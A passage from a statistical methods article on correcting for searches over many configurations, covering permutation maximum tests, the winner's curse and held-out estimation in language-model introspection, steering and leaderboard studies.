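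The experiment in *Latent Introspection* provides some evidence that the model's answers depend on which concept was injected. The model had to pick the concept from a numbered list of nine in shuffled order, so a tendency to say the concept's name would not help. In the best of 24 combinations of prompt and document, its answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such results show that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognizes them. *Latent Introspection* acknowledges this limit.

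### Where the researchers agree and disagree

None of these researchers disputes that injections change what models report about themselves, and most accept that detecting an injection and identifying it are at least partly separate. *Latent Introspection* is a partial exception. In its main model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (r = 0.68), but the correlation was not significant in the two larger models.

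Lindsey and Singh and colleagues disagree about what it shows when a model detects an injection. Lindsey requires the model's report to depend on an internal representation of the state itself, not just on a tendency to say a particular word. He says he has not shown this directly, but argues that a model must have registered the unusual state in some way to turn it into a "yes". Singh and colleagues answer that a simple program could detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own processing, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain length. They accept that an injection experiment tests access to something the prompt does not contain, and they do not conclude that models lack introspection. They add that even passing their three-answer test would not show introspection in the strong sense.

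Lederman and Mahowald use a less demanding standard, under which content-agnostic detection counts as a form of introspection. They compare their models to people in psychology experiments who notice an effect and then invent an explanation for it. *Latent Introspection* claims only that a model can report an intervention, and explicitly does not claim that the model monitors its own thinking. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "introspection" should cover, which control conditions can't settle.

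Experiments can address other parts of the dispute. Singh and colleagues suggest separating the state that a model supposedly represents from the cue that might trigger its report. If a model may be responding only to the length of its activations, researchers can lengthen the activations without injecting a concept, or inject a concept while keeping the activations at their normal length, and see which changes the answer.

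## Testing the best configuration against the best that chance can do

A control condition shows what one configuration scores when the claimed capacity is absent. A researcher who reports the best of 75 configurations needs to know the best score that the same search would reach without the capacity. That score can easily be twice what a typical configuration scores without the capacity. The maximum-statistic test estimates it by repeating the whole search on shuffled data.

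### The test, step by step

1. Score every configuration on the real data.
2. Record the highest score, T.
3. Shuffle the labels once, and use the same shuffled labels in every configuration.
4. Score every configuration again and record the highest score, T*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times.
6. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles with T* ≥ T) / (B + 1).

The labels are whatever the answers should depend on if the claim is true, such as the injected concepts.

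*Permutation inference for the general linear model* traces permutation tests back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Westfall and Young extended resampling to large sets of tests in 1993. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Holmes, 2002) explained the approach to brain-imaging researchers, with worked examples and free software.

The family-wise error rate is the chance that a set of tests produces at least one false finding. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* points out that this happens exactly when the highest null score passes the threshold, so the highest score is enough to control the rate. If the highest score from shuffled data passes a threshold only 5% of the time, the family-wise error rate at that threshold is 5%.

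The 1 in the formula counts the real result among the possible draws, as in the test against random networks. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows what happens when researchers leave the 1 out and divide the count by B. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, they get a false finding 9.5% of the time. Worse, they can get a p-value of exactly zero, which stays zero when they multiply it by the number of tests to correct for the search. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and about 30 genes get p = 0 even if no gene has an effect. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proofs and the conditions under which the formula with the 1 is exact.

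### Why every configuration gets the same shuffle

Neighboring layers tend to give the same answers on the same trials, so their scores rise and fall together. They still do after a shuffle that gives each trial the same new label at every layer. Suppose the researchers injected "trumpets" on trial 17, and the shuffle relabels that trial "bread". Two layers that gave the same answer on that trial still get the same grade for it. Shuffling each layer separately would make 75 overlapping cells behave like 75 independent ones. The best shuffled score would usually come out too high, and the test would miss real effects.

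Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, describe strongly dependent tests as carrying the information of fewer "effective" tests. A joint shuffle adjusts for this without an estimate of how many effective tests there are.

*ALICE and the Caterpillar* (Preti, De Francisci Morales and Riondato, 2025) defines a null model as the set of all datasets that share chosen properties with the real one, together with a probability for each. In the shuffle used here, the shared properties are the guesses in each cell, the concepts and the grader. Only the pairing of guesses with concepts changes.

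The concept labels must be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, but the configurations need not be, so layer 20 can behave quite differently from layer 80. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, stress that the test assumes observations are exchangeable within each test, not between tests.

Each permutation must still move all trials with the same concept together. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* describes a similar restriction in brain imaging, where researchers treat only people, not successive scans of one person, as interchangeable.

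Even whole concepts may not be interchangeable. Suppose long steering vectors make the model guess "apple", short ones make it deny everything, and the words for fruit happen to have long vectors. The real score will exceed the shuffled ones, although the guesses depend only on the vectors' length. Shuffling only among concepts with vectors of similar length would solve this. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) recommends such restricted shuffles whenever the data come in groups.

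### An example with 50 concepts and 75 configurations

Suppose researchers inject each of 50 concepts once in each of 75 configurations and record the model's 3,750 guesses. The guess is usually "apple". A lenient grader accepts "apple" for six of the concepts, including fruit, orchard and cider.

A model that says "apple" on every trial scores 6 out of 50, or 12%, in every cell. A researcher who assumes that a guess has a 1 in 50 chance of being right will calculate p = 0.0005 for each cell. All 75 cells then pass even a strict correction for 75 tests, which requires p below 0.00067. Yet the guesses contain no information about the injected concept. Every shuffled maximum is also 12%, so the maximum-statistic test gives p = 1.

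Now suppose that in each cell the model says "apple" on 38 trials and something else on the other 12, and that the grader accepts each of these other answers for two concepts. After a shuffle, a typical cell gets about 5 answers right, nearly all of them apples. The p-value for the best cell depends on its score and on how much the cells overlap:

| Right answers in the best cell | p if the cells' answers are unrelated | p if all cells give the same answers |
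|---|---|---|
| 8 of 50 (16%) | about 0.8 | about 0.02 |
| 10 of 50 (20%) | about 0.02 | about 0.0004 |
| 13 of 50 (26%) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

These figures assume 9,999 shuffles, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.0001. A best cell of 16% is eight times the naive chance rate. That is fairly good evidence if the 75 cells all give the same answers, but unremarkable if they are unrelated. A real sweep will fall between these two cases, and the joint shuffle gives the appropriate p-value for it. Separate shuffles would give a p-value of about 0.8 whether the cells were identical or unrelated.

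None of this requires new runs of the model. The researchers grade each distinct guess once against all 50 concepts, without telling the grader which concept was injected. With 300 distinct guesses, this takes 15,000 judgments. Each shuffle then only requires looking up grades in this table of judgments, so a laptop can run thousands of shuffles in seconds.

A low p-value here means that the guesses carry information about the injected concept, which ordinary steering could also produce.

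### Repeating the whole search

The shuffled search has to include every choice that depended on the results. Winkler and colleagues say that brain-imaging researchers tend to overlook this form of multiple testing, for example when they process the same images in several ways and test each version. They solve the problem by using the same shuffle for all versions. In the example above, picking the better of two graders' scores would double the number of scores to 150. But if the two graders nearly always agree, the best shuffled score will hardly rise, so including both makes the test only slightly stricter.

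A search is harder to repeat on shuffled data when its later steps depend on earlier results. Suppose researchers scan every tenth layer, find a peak at layer 30, and then test layers 26 to 34 closely. On shuffled data, the coarse scan might peak at layer 60, but the researchers have no answers from the neighboring layers to grade in the second stage. They can run the full grid, or use new concepts in the second stage and base the statistical test only on those. The shuffled search also can't include prompts that they tried and abandoned without saving the answers.

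The scores also need to be on a comparable scale before anyone takes the maximum. Suppose that 10% of answers are correct by chance, and that strong injections leave only 10 coherent answers in each of 15 cells, while the other 60 cells have 50 each. If the cells are independent, at least one of the 15 small cells will reach 40% by chance in about 18% of shuffles, so a cell must score 50% to pass at the 5% level for the whole sweep. A cell with 15 right answers out of 50 would then fail, although guessing would produce a score that high in such a cell less than once in 10,000 tries.

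The remedy is to convert each cell's score to its own p-value and use the lowest p-value instead of the highest score, which is the version Meinshausen and colleagues analyze. The researcher needs only one set of shuffles to compute both the individual p-values and the distribution of the lowest one.

### Detection needs sham injections

Shuffling the concepts can't test detection. The answer "yes, I notice something" is equally correct whichever concept the researchers injected, so the detection rate is the same after every shuffle.

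To test detection, researchers have to shuffle the labels "injected" and "not injected", but the usual control trials are not suited to this. A trial without an injection has no layer or strength, so all 75 configurations share the same controls. Researchers can't tell from zero false alarms in 100 such trials how often a meaningless disturbance at a particular layer and strength would produce a "yes". That rate can vary widely between configurations: Lindsey's random vectors produced no detections at lower strengths but 9 in 100 trials at the highest. If meaningless vectors produced a "yes" 9% of the time in 15 independent configurations of 50 trials each, the best configuration would show a detection rate of 16% to 17% on average.

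Each configuration therefore needs its own sham injections, which use the same layer, strength and token positions as the real ones but lack whatever the claim is about. If the claim is that the model detects concepts, the sham can be a random vector of the same length that varies like real activations. The researchers pair each concept with a sham and score each cell by the detection rate for real injections minus the rate for shams. For each shuffle, they toss a coin for every pair and, if it lands heads, swap that pair's "real" and "sham" labels in all 75 cells. They then take the highest difference among the cells, as before.

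If the claim is only that the model detects any disturbance, a random vector can't serve as the sham, because it is a disturbance too. The comparison should instead keep the injection and change the question the model is asked, in every configuration.

This test requires new model runs. Using one sham injection for each real one would double the sweep, which would have added 61,575 trials to Lederman and Mahowald's study of Qwen.

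### The best of several random guessers

When the null model is blind guessing, a formula can replace the shuffles. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, derived it for researchers who try many prompts and report the one with the highest accuracy. Suppose that t guessers each answer n questions, independently of one another, and that each answer has probability p of being right. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers right, which comes from the binomial distribution. All t guessers get at most k right with probability F(k)^t. Subtracting the probability that they all get at most k − 1 right leaves the probability that the best one gets exactly k. The average accuracy of the best guesser is therefore

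(1/n) × the sum over k, from 0 to n, of k × [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t]

with F(−1) = 0. For 100 yes-or-no questions and 10 guessers, it is 57.5%, compared with 50% for a single guesser. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers to reach 57.5%. In the earlier task with ten positions and 50 trials per cell, the best of 75 guessers averages about 21%, a little more than twice the chance rate.

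Yauney and Mimno applied the baseline to six language models of about 7 billion parameters, whose weights they had compressed to make the tests harder. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 16 tasks after seeing one, two or four solved examples. For each of the 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples, they tried up to 200 choices of examples and kept the best accuracy. This was higher than the expected accuracy of one random guesser in 255 combinations, but in 56 of those (22%) it was lower than the expected best accuracy among as many random guessers as there were choices tried. Four tasks accounted for 44 of the 56.

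Exceeding this baseline is not strong evidence of ability. It is an average, so a set of pure guessers will exceed it about half the time. A better measure is the probability that the best of t guessers gets at least k right:

1 − F(k − 1)^t

A single guesser gets 60 or more out of 100 right about 3% of the time, but the best of ten guessers does so 25% of the time. If the best of ten prompts scores 60%, its score is above the 57.5% baseline but not statistically significant.

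The formula also assumes that the configurations guess independently, whereas different prompts often lead a model to the same wrong answers. This overlap usually lowers the best score that chance can reach, so some of the 56 results may reflect a weak but real ability. On the other hand, the formula doesn't account for a model's favorite answers combined with a lenient grader, as in the "apple" example. Researchers who have saved the individual answers can use the shuffle test, which handles both problems. The formula is most useful to readers who know only the number of trials and the number of configurations.

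### How the best score grows with the search

A natural worry is that a very large search would make any result unconvincing. In fact, the best score that chance can reach grows slowly. Gröger and colleagues give a bound that holds even when the configurations overlap. Let μ be the average score of a null cell, and suppose that high scores are at least as rare as in a bell curve of width σ:

probability that one cell scores μ + x or more ≤ exp(−x² / 2σ²)

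The chance that at least one of M cells scores this high is at most the sum of their individual chances:

probability that the best cell scores μ + x or more ≤ M × exp(−x² / 2σ²)

The right-hand side falls below 1 only when x is greater than σ√(2 log M), where log is the natural logarithm, and it then falls very quickly. The best score will therefore rarely be much higher than that. Averaging over all values of x gives

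average best score ≤ μ + 3σ√(log M)

for any search of at least two cells. Their proof contains a tighter version, by which the average best score is at most 3.3σ above μ for 75 cells and at most 4.5σ above it for 7,500.

The best score expected by chance grows slowly with the number of cells searched, even if the cells are independent, and overlap between them makes it lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 averages 3.2, and the best of 10,000 averages 3.9. In the task with ten positions and 1,000 trials per cell, the best of 100 blind guessers would score about 12.5%, and the best of 10,000 about 14%. A researcher who expects a success rate of 30% can therefore search widely, provided the test accounts for the search.

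The growth is still enough to mislead. In simulations with unrelated networks, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest similarity between any two layers was higher in networks with 128 layers than in networks with 2. Correcting each pair of layers separately did not remove this effect, but applying the correction to the maximum did.

### Which correction supports which claim

A low p-value from the maximum-statistic test supports the claim that at least one configuration works. Researchers often also want to know which ones work. The table lists several methods for deciding this and gives the rule each uses in a sweep of 75 configurations with a 5% error rate.

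| Method | Rule | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | A cell passes if its p-value is at most 0.05/75 | An effect in each cell that passes |
| Holm | Compare the lowest p-value with 0.05/75, the next with 0.05/74, and so on until one fails | An effect in each cell that passes |
| Maximum statistic | A cell passes if it beats the best shuffled score in at least 95% of shuffles | An effect in each cell that passes, under a condition explained below |
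| Step-down maximum | Remove the cells that passed, then compare the rest with the best shuffled score among themselves | The same, sometimes for more cells |
| Cluster test | Compare the largest group of adjacent high-scoring cells with the largest such group in each shuffle | An effect somewhere in the group |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most k × 0.05/75, and accept the k lowest | A list on which no more than 5% of the cells are false findings, on average |

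Bonferroni is the simplest correction and works however the cells overlap, but overlap makes it too strict. Suppose the 75 cells form ten groups, with identical results within each group and independent results between groups. A p-value threshold of 0.0051 would then hold the family-wise error rate at 5%, but Bonferroni sets the threshold at 0.00067, which lowers the error rate to about 0.7%. Bonferroni also needs more shuffles than the maximum-statistic test. If each cell's p-value comes from B shuffles, the lowest possible value is 1/(B + 1), so no cell can pass Bonferroni with fewer than 1,499 shuffles. The maximum-statistic test can reach 0.05 with 19, although more shuffles make its p-value more stable.

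Holm's method accepts every cell that Bonferroni accepts and sometimes more. But its first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's, so it offers no advantage to a researcher who only wants to show that some configuration works. For the same reason, the step-down version of the maximum test offers that researcher no advantage over the single-step version.

Meinshausen and colleagues compared these methods in simulations with 100 to 10,000 tests, ten of which had real effects. The Westfall–Young method, which uses the maximum statistic or the lowest p-value, had 20% to 250% more power than Holm's. The gain was largest when the tests were many and highly correlated. Adding the step-down procedure made very little difference, because removing ten tests from thousands hardly changes the maximum. The procedure might help more in a sweep where half of the layers show an effect.

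Using the maximum test to identify individual cells requires a condition called subset pivotality. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) defines it for any subset of tests without an effect: the joint distribution of their results must be the same whether or not the other tests have effects. For the maximum test, the paper requires this only of the highest score in the subset. The condition holds if each cell's score depends only on the labels and that cell's own answers, as in the example with 50 concepts. It can fail if the score compares a cell with the rest of the sweep, such as a layer's success rate minus the average over all layers, because a strong effect at layer 30 would lower the scores of every other layer. The test would still control the chance of a false finding when no cell has an effect, which is enough for an existence claim.

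Cluster tests are useful when an effect is weak but extends over several neighboring layers and strengths. The researcher sets a cutoff, such as a success rate of 15%, and measures the largest group of adjacent cells above it. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* found that, in recordings of mouse brains, this method controlled the error rate when the null distribution came from shuffles, but a formula based on assumptions about the noise did not. The results depend on the cutoff, so the researcher should choose it before seeing the scores. A significant cluster at layers 25 to 40 doesn't show that layer 40 works, because the effect might be confined to layer 30.

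The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate and is much more lenient than the Bonferroni correction. If 20 cells pass, the 20th lowest p-value can be as high as 0.013, about twenty times the Bonferroni threshold. The standard guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence. It applies to the list of passing cells as a whole, so it does not cover a claim that one cell, picked out as the most interesting, is established.

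A claim that the capacity appears under every prompt needs a different test. Winkler and colleagues distinguish rejecting a joint null hypothesis when any test is significant from rejecting it only when all of them are. If a researcher claims that injection works with each of ten prompts, all ten results must be significant at the 5% level. The thresholds need no correction for the number of prompts, because a prompt with no effect will fail its own test at least 95% of the time. This approach has low power, since one noisy prompt can make the whole test fail.

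### A search over neurons and diagnoses

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) reports a large search with a Bonferroni correction. Knauer and Rodner looked for single neurons that respond to one concept in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The data were emergency department records, and the concepts were diagnostic codes. In each of four prediction tasks, they searched every neuron-concept pair across 12 layers of 192 neurons each and reported the pair with the best combination of two scores. One score measures how high the neuron ranks among all neurons for that concept. The other, selectivity, measures how far the neuron's high rankings are confined to that concept.

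They multiplied the lower of the two p-values by twice the number of neurons times the number of concepts, so the correction covers the whole search and both scores. With 20 concepts, that would be about 92,000 tests. The best neuron-concept pair was significant in two of the four tasks. When the model predicted transfers to intensive care, a neuron in the last layer responded to congenital malformations with a selectivity of 0.73 out of 1 (p = 0.000002). When it predicted hospitalization, a neuron in layer 8 responded to transport accidents with a selectivity of 0.62 (p = 0.006).

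The ranking score could never have produced a significant result. With N neurons and C concepts, its lowest possible p-value is 1/N, and multiplying this by 2NC gives 2C, which is always more than 1. Ranking first is also no evidence of an effect, because some neuron must rank first for every concept, even in random data. In one task, the reported neuron ranked first among all 2,304, and its corrected p-value was 1.00. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that significance effectively depends on selectivity alone.

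The formula for the selectivity p-value assumes that a neuron's scores for different concepts are independent, but patients often have several related diagnoses. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge this limitation. Bonferroni can't correct it because, although it allows for any dependence between tests, it assumes that each p-value is correct. Researchers could avoid the independence assumption with a joint shuffle, in which they move each patient's complete set of diagnoses to another patient, recalculate selectivity for every neuron-concept pair, and record the highest value. This would preserve the links among diagnoses and among neurons while breaking any link between diagnoses and neurons.

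### Showing that one layer is better than another

None of the methods in the table tests whether the best layer is better than the others. Testing that requires comparing layers directly, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They used language models' activations to predict brain activity in people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method across 416 brain regions to find those whose activity a given layer could predict, and found a wide network in all three languages.

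Earlier studies had reported that deeper layers best predict regions that handle more complex aspects of language. To test this, Yang and colleagues calculated, for each pair of layers in a 12-layer model, how much better one layer predicted each person's brain activity than the other. They then randomly flipped the sign of each person's difference, which is the same as swapping the two layers' labels. For most pairs of layers, most regions showed no significant difference.

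They also resampled the original participants with replacement 5,000 times and counted how often the same layer came out best in each region. Every region has a best layer in any dataset, so a map of best layers will show a pattern even if the layers are equally good. In an injection sweep, if layer 30 came out best in only 40% of the resampled sets of concepts, we would have little reason to locate the capacity at that layer, even if the p-value for the whole sweep were very low.

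## Estimating the size of an effect after choosing where to look

The maximum-statistic test can show that at least one configuration works, but it doesn't correct the winning score, which is usually too high. This bias is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions. When nobody knows exactly what an oil field is worth, the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated its value most.

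### How much the best score overstates

If a sweep has 75 independent configurations with 50 trials each, and the true success rate is 10% everywhere, any given configuration has only a 0.94% chance of getting 11 or more successes. But at least one of the 75 does so in 51% of sweeps. The best configuration averages 10.65 successes, or 21.3%, the same as the best of 75 blind guessers under Yauney and Mimno's formula.

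This example illustrates inflation but does not estimate it for any published study. In real sweeps, the configurations overlap and some really are better than others, both of which usually reduce the inflation.

More trials also reduce the inflation, but slowly. With 200 trials per configuration the best averages 15.4%, and with 1,000 it averages 12.3%. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, derive the same relationship for language model leaderboards, where halving the winner's inflation takes about four times as many tasks. They ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks, rescored them on the other half, and repeated this 200 times for each of 14 benchmarks. The winner's two scores differed by 2.38 percentage points on average. Full benchmarks have twice as many tasks, so their inflation should be about 1.7 points, which is enough to matter when models are close. Xu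 and colleagues estimate that the two leaders' tied score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

### Why a claim of existence can survive

Selection can only pick from successes that occurred. If the true rate is zero in every configuration, the best one scores 0% whether the sweep covers 75 configurations or 75,000. A real sweep may contain a few spurious successes because graders make mistakes. But if one trial in 1,000 produced a spurious success, a sweep of 75 configurations with 50 trials each would have only about a 1 in 700 chance of including a configuration with three or more. Ten successes in one configuration would therefore be strong evidence of some effect, even if the observed rate of 20% greatly overstates its size.

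A researcher can also calculate a lower limit for the true rate. If a configuration chosen in advance succeeds on 10 of 50 trials, the researcher can be 95% confident that its true rate is at least 11%. If the configuration was instead chosen as the best of 75, dividing the 5% error rate by 75 lowers the limit to 6%. This limit requires no new trials and holds however much the configurations overlap, but it is not an estimate of the true rate.

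### Choosing on some concepts and measuring on others

The most direct way to get an unbiased estimate is to measure the winner on data that played no part in choosing it:

1. Before looking at any results, randomly divide the concepts into a selection set and a measurement set.
2. Run the whole sweep on the selection set.
3. Fix the layer, strength, prompt, grader, filters and scoring rule.
4. Run that one configuration on the measurement set and report the result, whatever it is.

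If researchers divide 500 concepts equally between the sweep and the measurement, a sweep of 75 configurations takes 18,750 trials and the measurement takes 250. The main drawback is a loss of precision. With half the concepts, researchers are more likely to choose a worse configuration, and a measured rate of 20% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points instead of 1.8. They can avoid this loss by using all 500 concepts for the sweep and writing new ones for the measurement. Testing 500 new concepts at a single configuration would have added less than 1% to the 61,575 trials Lederman and Mahowald ran on Qwen.

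If the researchers dislike the result and choose another configuration, the measurement set has become part of the search, and they need a new set.

A very large search does not always inflate the estimated effect by much. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, steered two models towards answers that fit six personality traits, and tested all 4,960 ways of choosing three layers. For each model and trait, they compared the three layers that did best on the test questions with the three that did best on separate questions. The two choices did equally well on the test questions in six of twelve cases, and the average gap was only about 0.7 percentage points. The largest gap (14.9 against 11.1) occurred in a case with only eight test questions. Many sets of layers had similar effects, so the search had far fewer than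 4,960 independent chances of finding a high score by luck.

### New concepts or new samples

Researchers could instead rerun the winning configuration on the same concepts, letting the model's random choice of tokens vary. This averages out the luck in individual answers, but not the luck in which concepts happen to work at that layer and strength. Suppose that in each configuration the model always detects 10% of all possible concepts and never detects the rest, with a different 10% for each configuration. A sweep with 50 concepts and 75 configurations will again find a best rate of about 21%. If the researchers rerun the winner on the same 50 concepts, they will get the same rate, however many trials they add. On new concepts, the winner's rate will average 10%.

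New concepts are therefore the fairer test of a claim about injected concepts in general. New samples are enough if the claim concerns only the concepts tested, such as whether a model can detect one particular vector for deception. The new concepts should also be the kind the claim covers, because testing 500 more concrete nouns reveals little about abstract ideas. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested their method for choosing layers this way, training it on five traits and applying it to the sixth. On one of their models, the method kept a median of 88% of the effect it had when its training included that trait.

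### Cross-validation with the choice inside each fold

When concepts are scarce, cross-validation lets a researcher use each one both to choose a configuration and to estimate its success rate. The researcher divides 50 concepts into five groups, or folds, of ten. They choose the best configuration on four folds, record its success rate on the fifth, and repeat this until every fold has been left out once. The average of the five rates is the estimate. In the example where every configuration has a true rate of 10%, the estimate would average 10%. If the researcher has saved the answers from the sweep, they need no new trials.

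The choice of settings must be repeated inside each cross-validation fold. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated genetic datasets with 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 random measurements, so no classifier could do better than 50% errors on new samples. When they used the same cross-validation to choose a classifier's settings and to estimate its error with those settings, the estimated error was below 30% in 18.5% of datasets for one type of classifier and in 38% for another. Repeating the choice inside each fold, a procedure called nested cross-validation, nearly eliminated the bias. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the statistician Stone had already described this procedure.

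Nested cross-validation estimates the performance of the whole procedure, which is to search and then use the winner. The search may pick different layers in different folds, and then the estimate doesn't measure the performance of any single layer. The rates from the five folds also depend on searches over mostly the same data, which makes a confidence interval harder to calculate.

Another option is to split the data in half at random many times, each time choosing a winner on one half and measuring it on the other, and average the results. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared this with other ways of reporting the best prompt from an automatic search, using math and law questions and 11 open models. The winner's score on the questions that selected it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Most of this gap may not be inflation,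 because the reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and the best prompt may really be better than that average. The weights are so similar that a prompt scoring 30% counts only 5% more than one scoring 25%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap partly reflects the difference between reporting rules. The split-half score is a fairer comparison, and averaged over ten random splits it was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the same-data score.

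### Fixing the configuration in advance

A researcher who takes the configuration from theory or from another model has no selection bias to correct and can use every trial for measurement. For example, Hahami and colleagues report that earlier work placed the introspection circuit about 70% of the way through Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Someone studying a new model could commit to that depth.

The fixed setting may miss the effect. On Qwen, 70% of the way through the model is about layer 66. In Lederman and Mahowald's sweep, that is close to the peak for identification but far from the peak for detection, which is at layer 30. Strengths are even harder to transfer, because they are not comparable between studies. A low rate at a fixed configuration is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the capacity, but a high rate needs no correction for selection.

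### Correcting the score without new data

Shrinkage moves the best score towards the average of all the scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for choosing among candidate improvements to an AI system, which carries over to a sweep as

expected true rate = average score + h² × (best score − average score)

Here h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between configurations. Suppose 75 configurations with 50 trials each average 10%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the best scores 24%. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so it accounts for about 18 of the total variance of 36. This makes h² 0.5 and the corrected estimate 17%. If all the variance came from chance, h² would be 0 and the estimate would be 10%.

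Shrinkage can work well. In simulated clinical trials, *Meta-analysis with a single study* found that it cut the average overstatement among significant results from 0.21 to −0.01. But the formula assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve around a common average, which can be far from true in a sweep. Suppose 70 configurations never succeed and five have a true rate of 20%. The best of the five will score about 27% on average, and the formula lowers this only to about 25%, because most of the variance comes from real differences between configurations. Shrinkage can also make an estimate too low. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* found that shrinkage did very well when all treatments were equally effective, but had a larger bias than the uncorrected estimate when their effects differed widely.

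Genetics researchers, who pick the largest effects from scans of the whole genome, have a version that makes no assumption about how the true effects are distributed. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes it for z, an effect divided by its standard error:

expected true value = z + slope of log p(z)

Here p(z) is the distribution of all the observed z-scores. Among high scores, p(z) falls as z rises, so the slope is negative and lowers the estimate. The method needs enough scores to estimate that slope, and 75 overlapping configurations are very few for that.

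Selective inference computes an interval of true rates for which the observed score would be typical among searches that this configuration wins. It needs no extra data and no assumption that the configurations resemble each other, but as Xu and colleagues note, each selection procedure requires its own derivation. The intervals can also be very wide when the winner barely beat the runner-up.

Xu and colleagues prefer to simulate the selection. To apply their method to a sweep, a researcher would draw a random sample of concepts with replacement, somewhat smaller than the original set, and find the winner in that sample. The researcher would then record how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full set, average this excess over thousands of samples, scale it down to allow for the smaller samples, and subtract it from the original best score. On the 14 benchmarks,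 this reduced the average discrepancy from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations where the true scores were known, it cut the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error in a single case fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. Because the correction removes most of the bias but much less of the noise, researchers who can run new trials should still do so.

### Reporting the average as well as the best

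Even an accurate best score describes only one configuration. In Hahami and colleagues' task of finding which of ten sentences contains an injection, where chance is 10%, untrained Llama-3B averaged 14.4% over all layers and strengths but reached 100% at its best setting. Luck can't explain the 100%, since a guesser would get even ten out of ten right only once in ten billion attempts. But the average shows how rare such success is. Hahami and colleagues tested every third layer at four strengths, or about 40 configurations for this model. Two perfect configurations and 38 at chance would average 14.5%, almost the same as the observed average.

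After Hahami and colleagues trained the model on the task, its average rose to 34.7%, while its best score stayed at 100%. The best scores alone would hide this improvement, and the averages alone would suggest that the untrained model could barely do the task. The trained average is slightly favorable because they reported the best of up to three rounds of training, and they chose that round using the same 50 test concepts, though they did not train the model on them.

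Both numbers also depend on what the researchers tested. Adding another 40 configurations that did nothing would have lowered the untrained model's average from 14.4% to 12.2%. Its best score fell from 100% to about 65% in another test, which should have been easier because it had five sentences instead of ten. That test also used 1,000 concepts instead of 50 and apparently a different prompt. The best score therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and a plot of every configuration would be more informative than either number.

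### Choosing among private versions of a model

Companies can search over whole models in the same way. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they released. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta in the period leading up to the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

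To see how much choosing the best score could help, researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising, but a company that published only the higher score would still benefit from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and part of that wider gap probably reflects a real difference in quality.

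The size of the advantage is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain in its simulation at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated versions differ. LMArena estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this inflation disappears as new votes arrive. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the simulation includes the benefit of finding a version that really is better, whereas LMArena's figure covers only luck in the votes.

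If a company tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the released model's score as provisional until that model has received 2,000 new votes. A score based only on those new votes would be a held-out measurement. If the score also counts the 3,000 votes that guided the choice, 60% of the original inflation will remain. New votes don't remove the advantage of choosing the best of 27 models over submitting one, because some of the 27 may really be better at winning votes.

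## How many trials, concepts, prompts and graders are enough

Measuring the winning configuration on held-out concepts removes the bias from choosing it, but the result can still look more precise than it is. Precision depends on the number of independent observations, and thousands of answers may contain only a few dozen.

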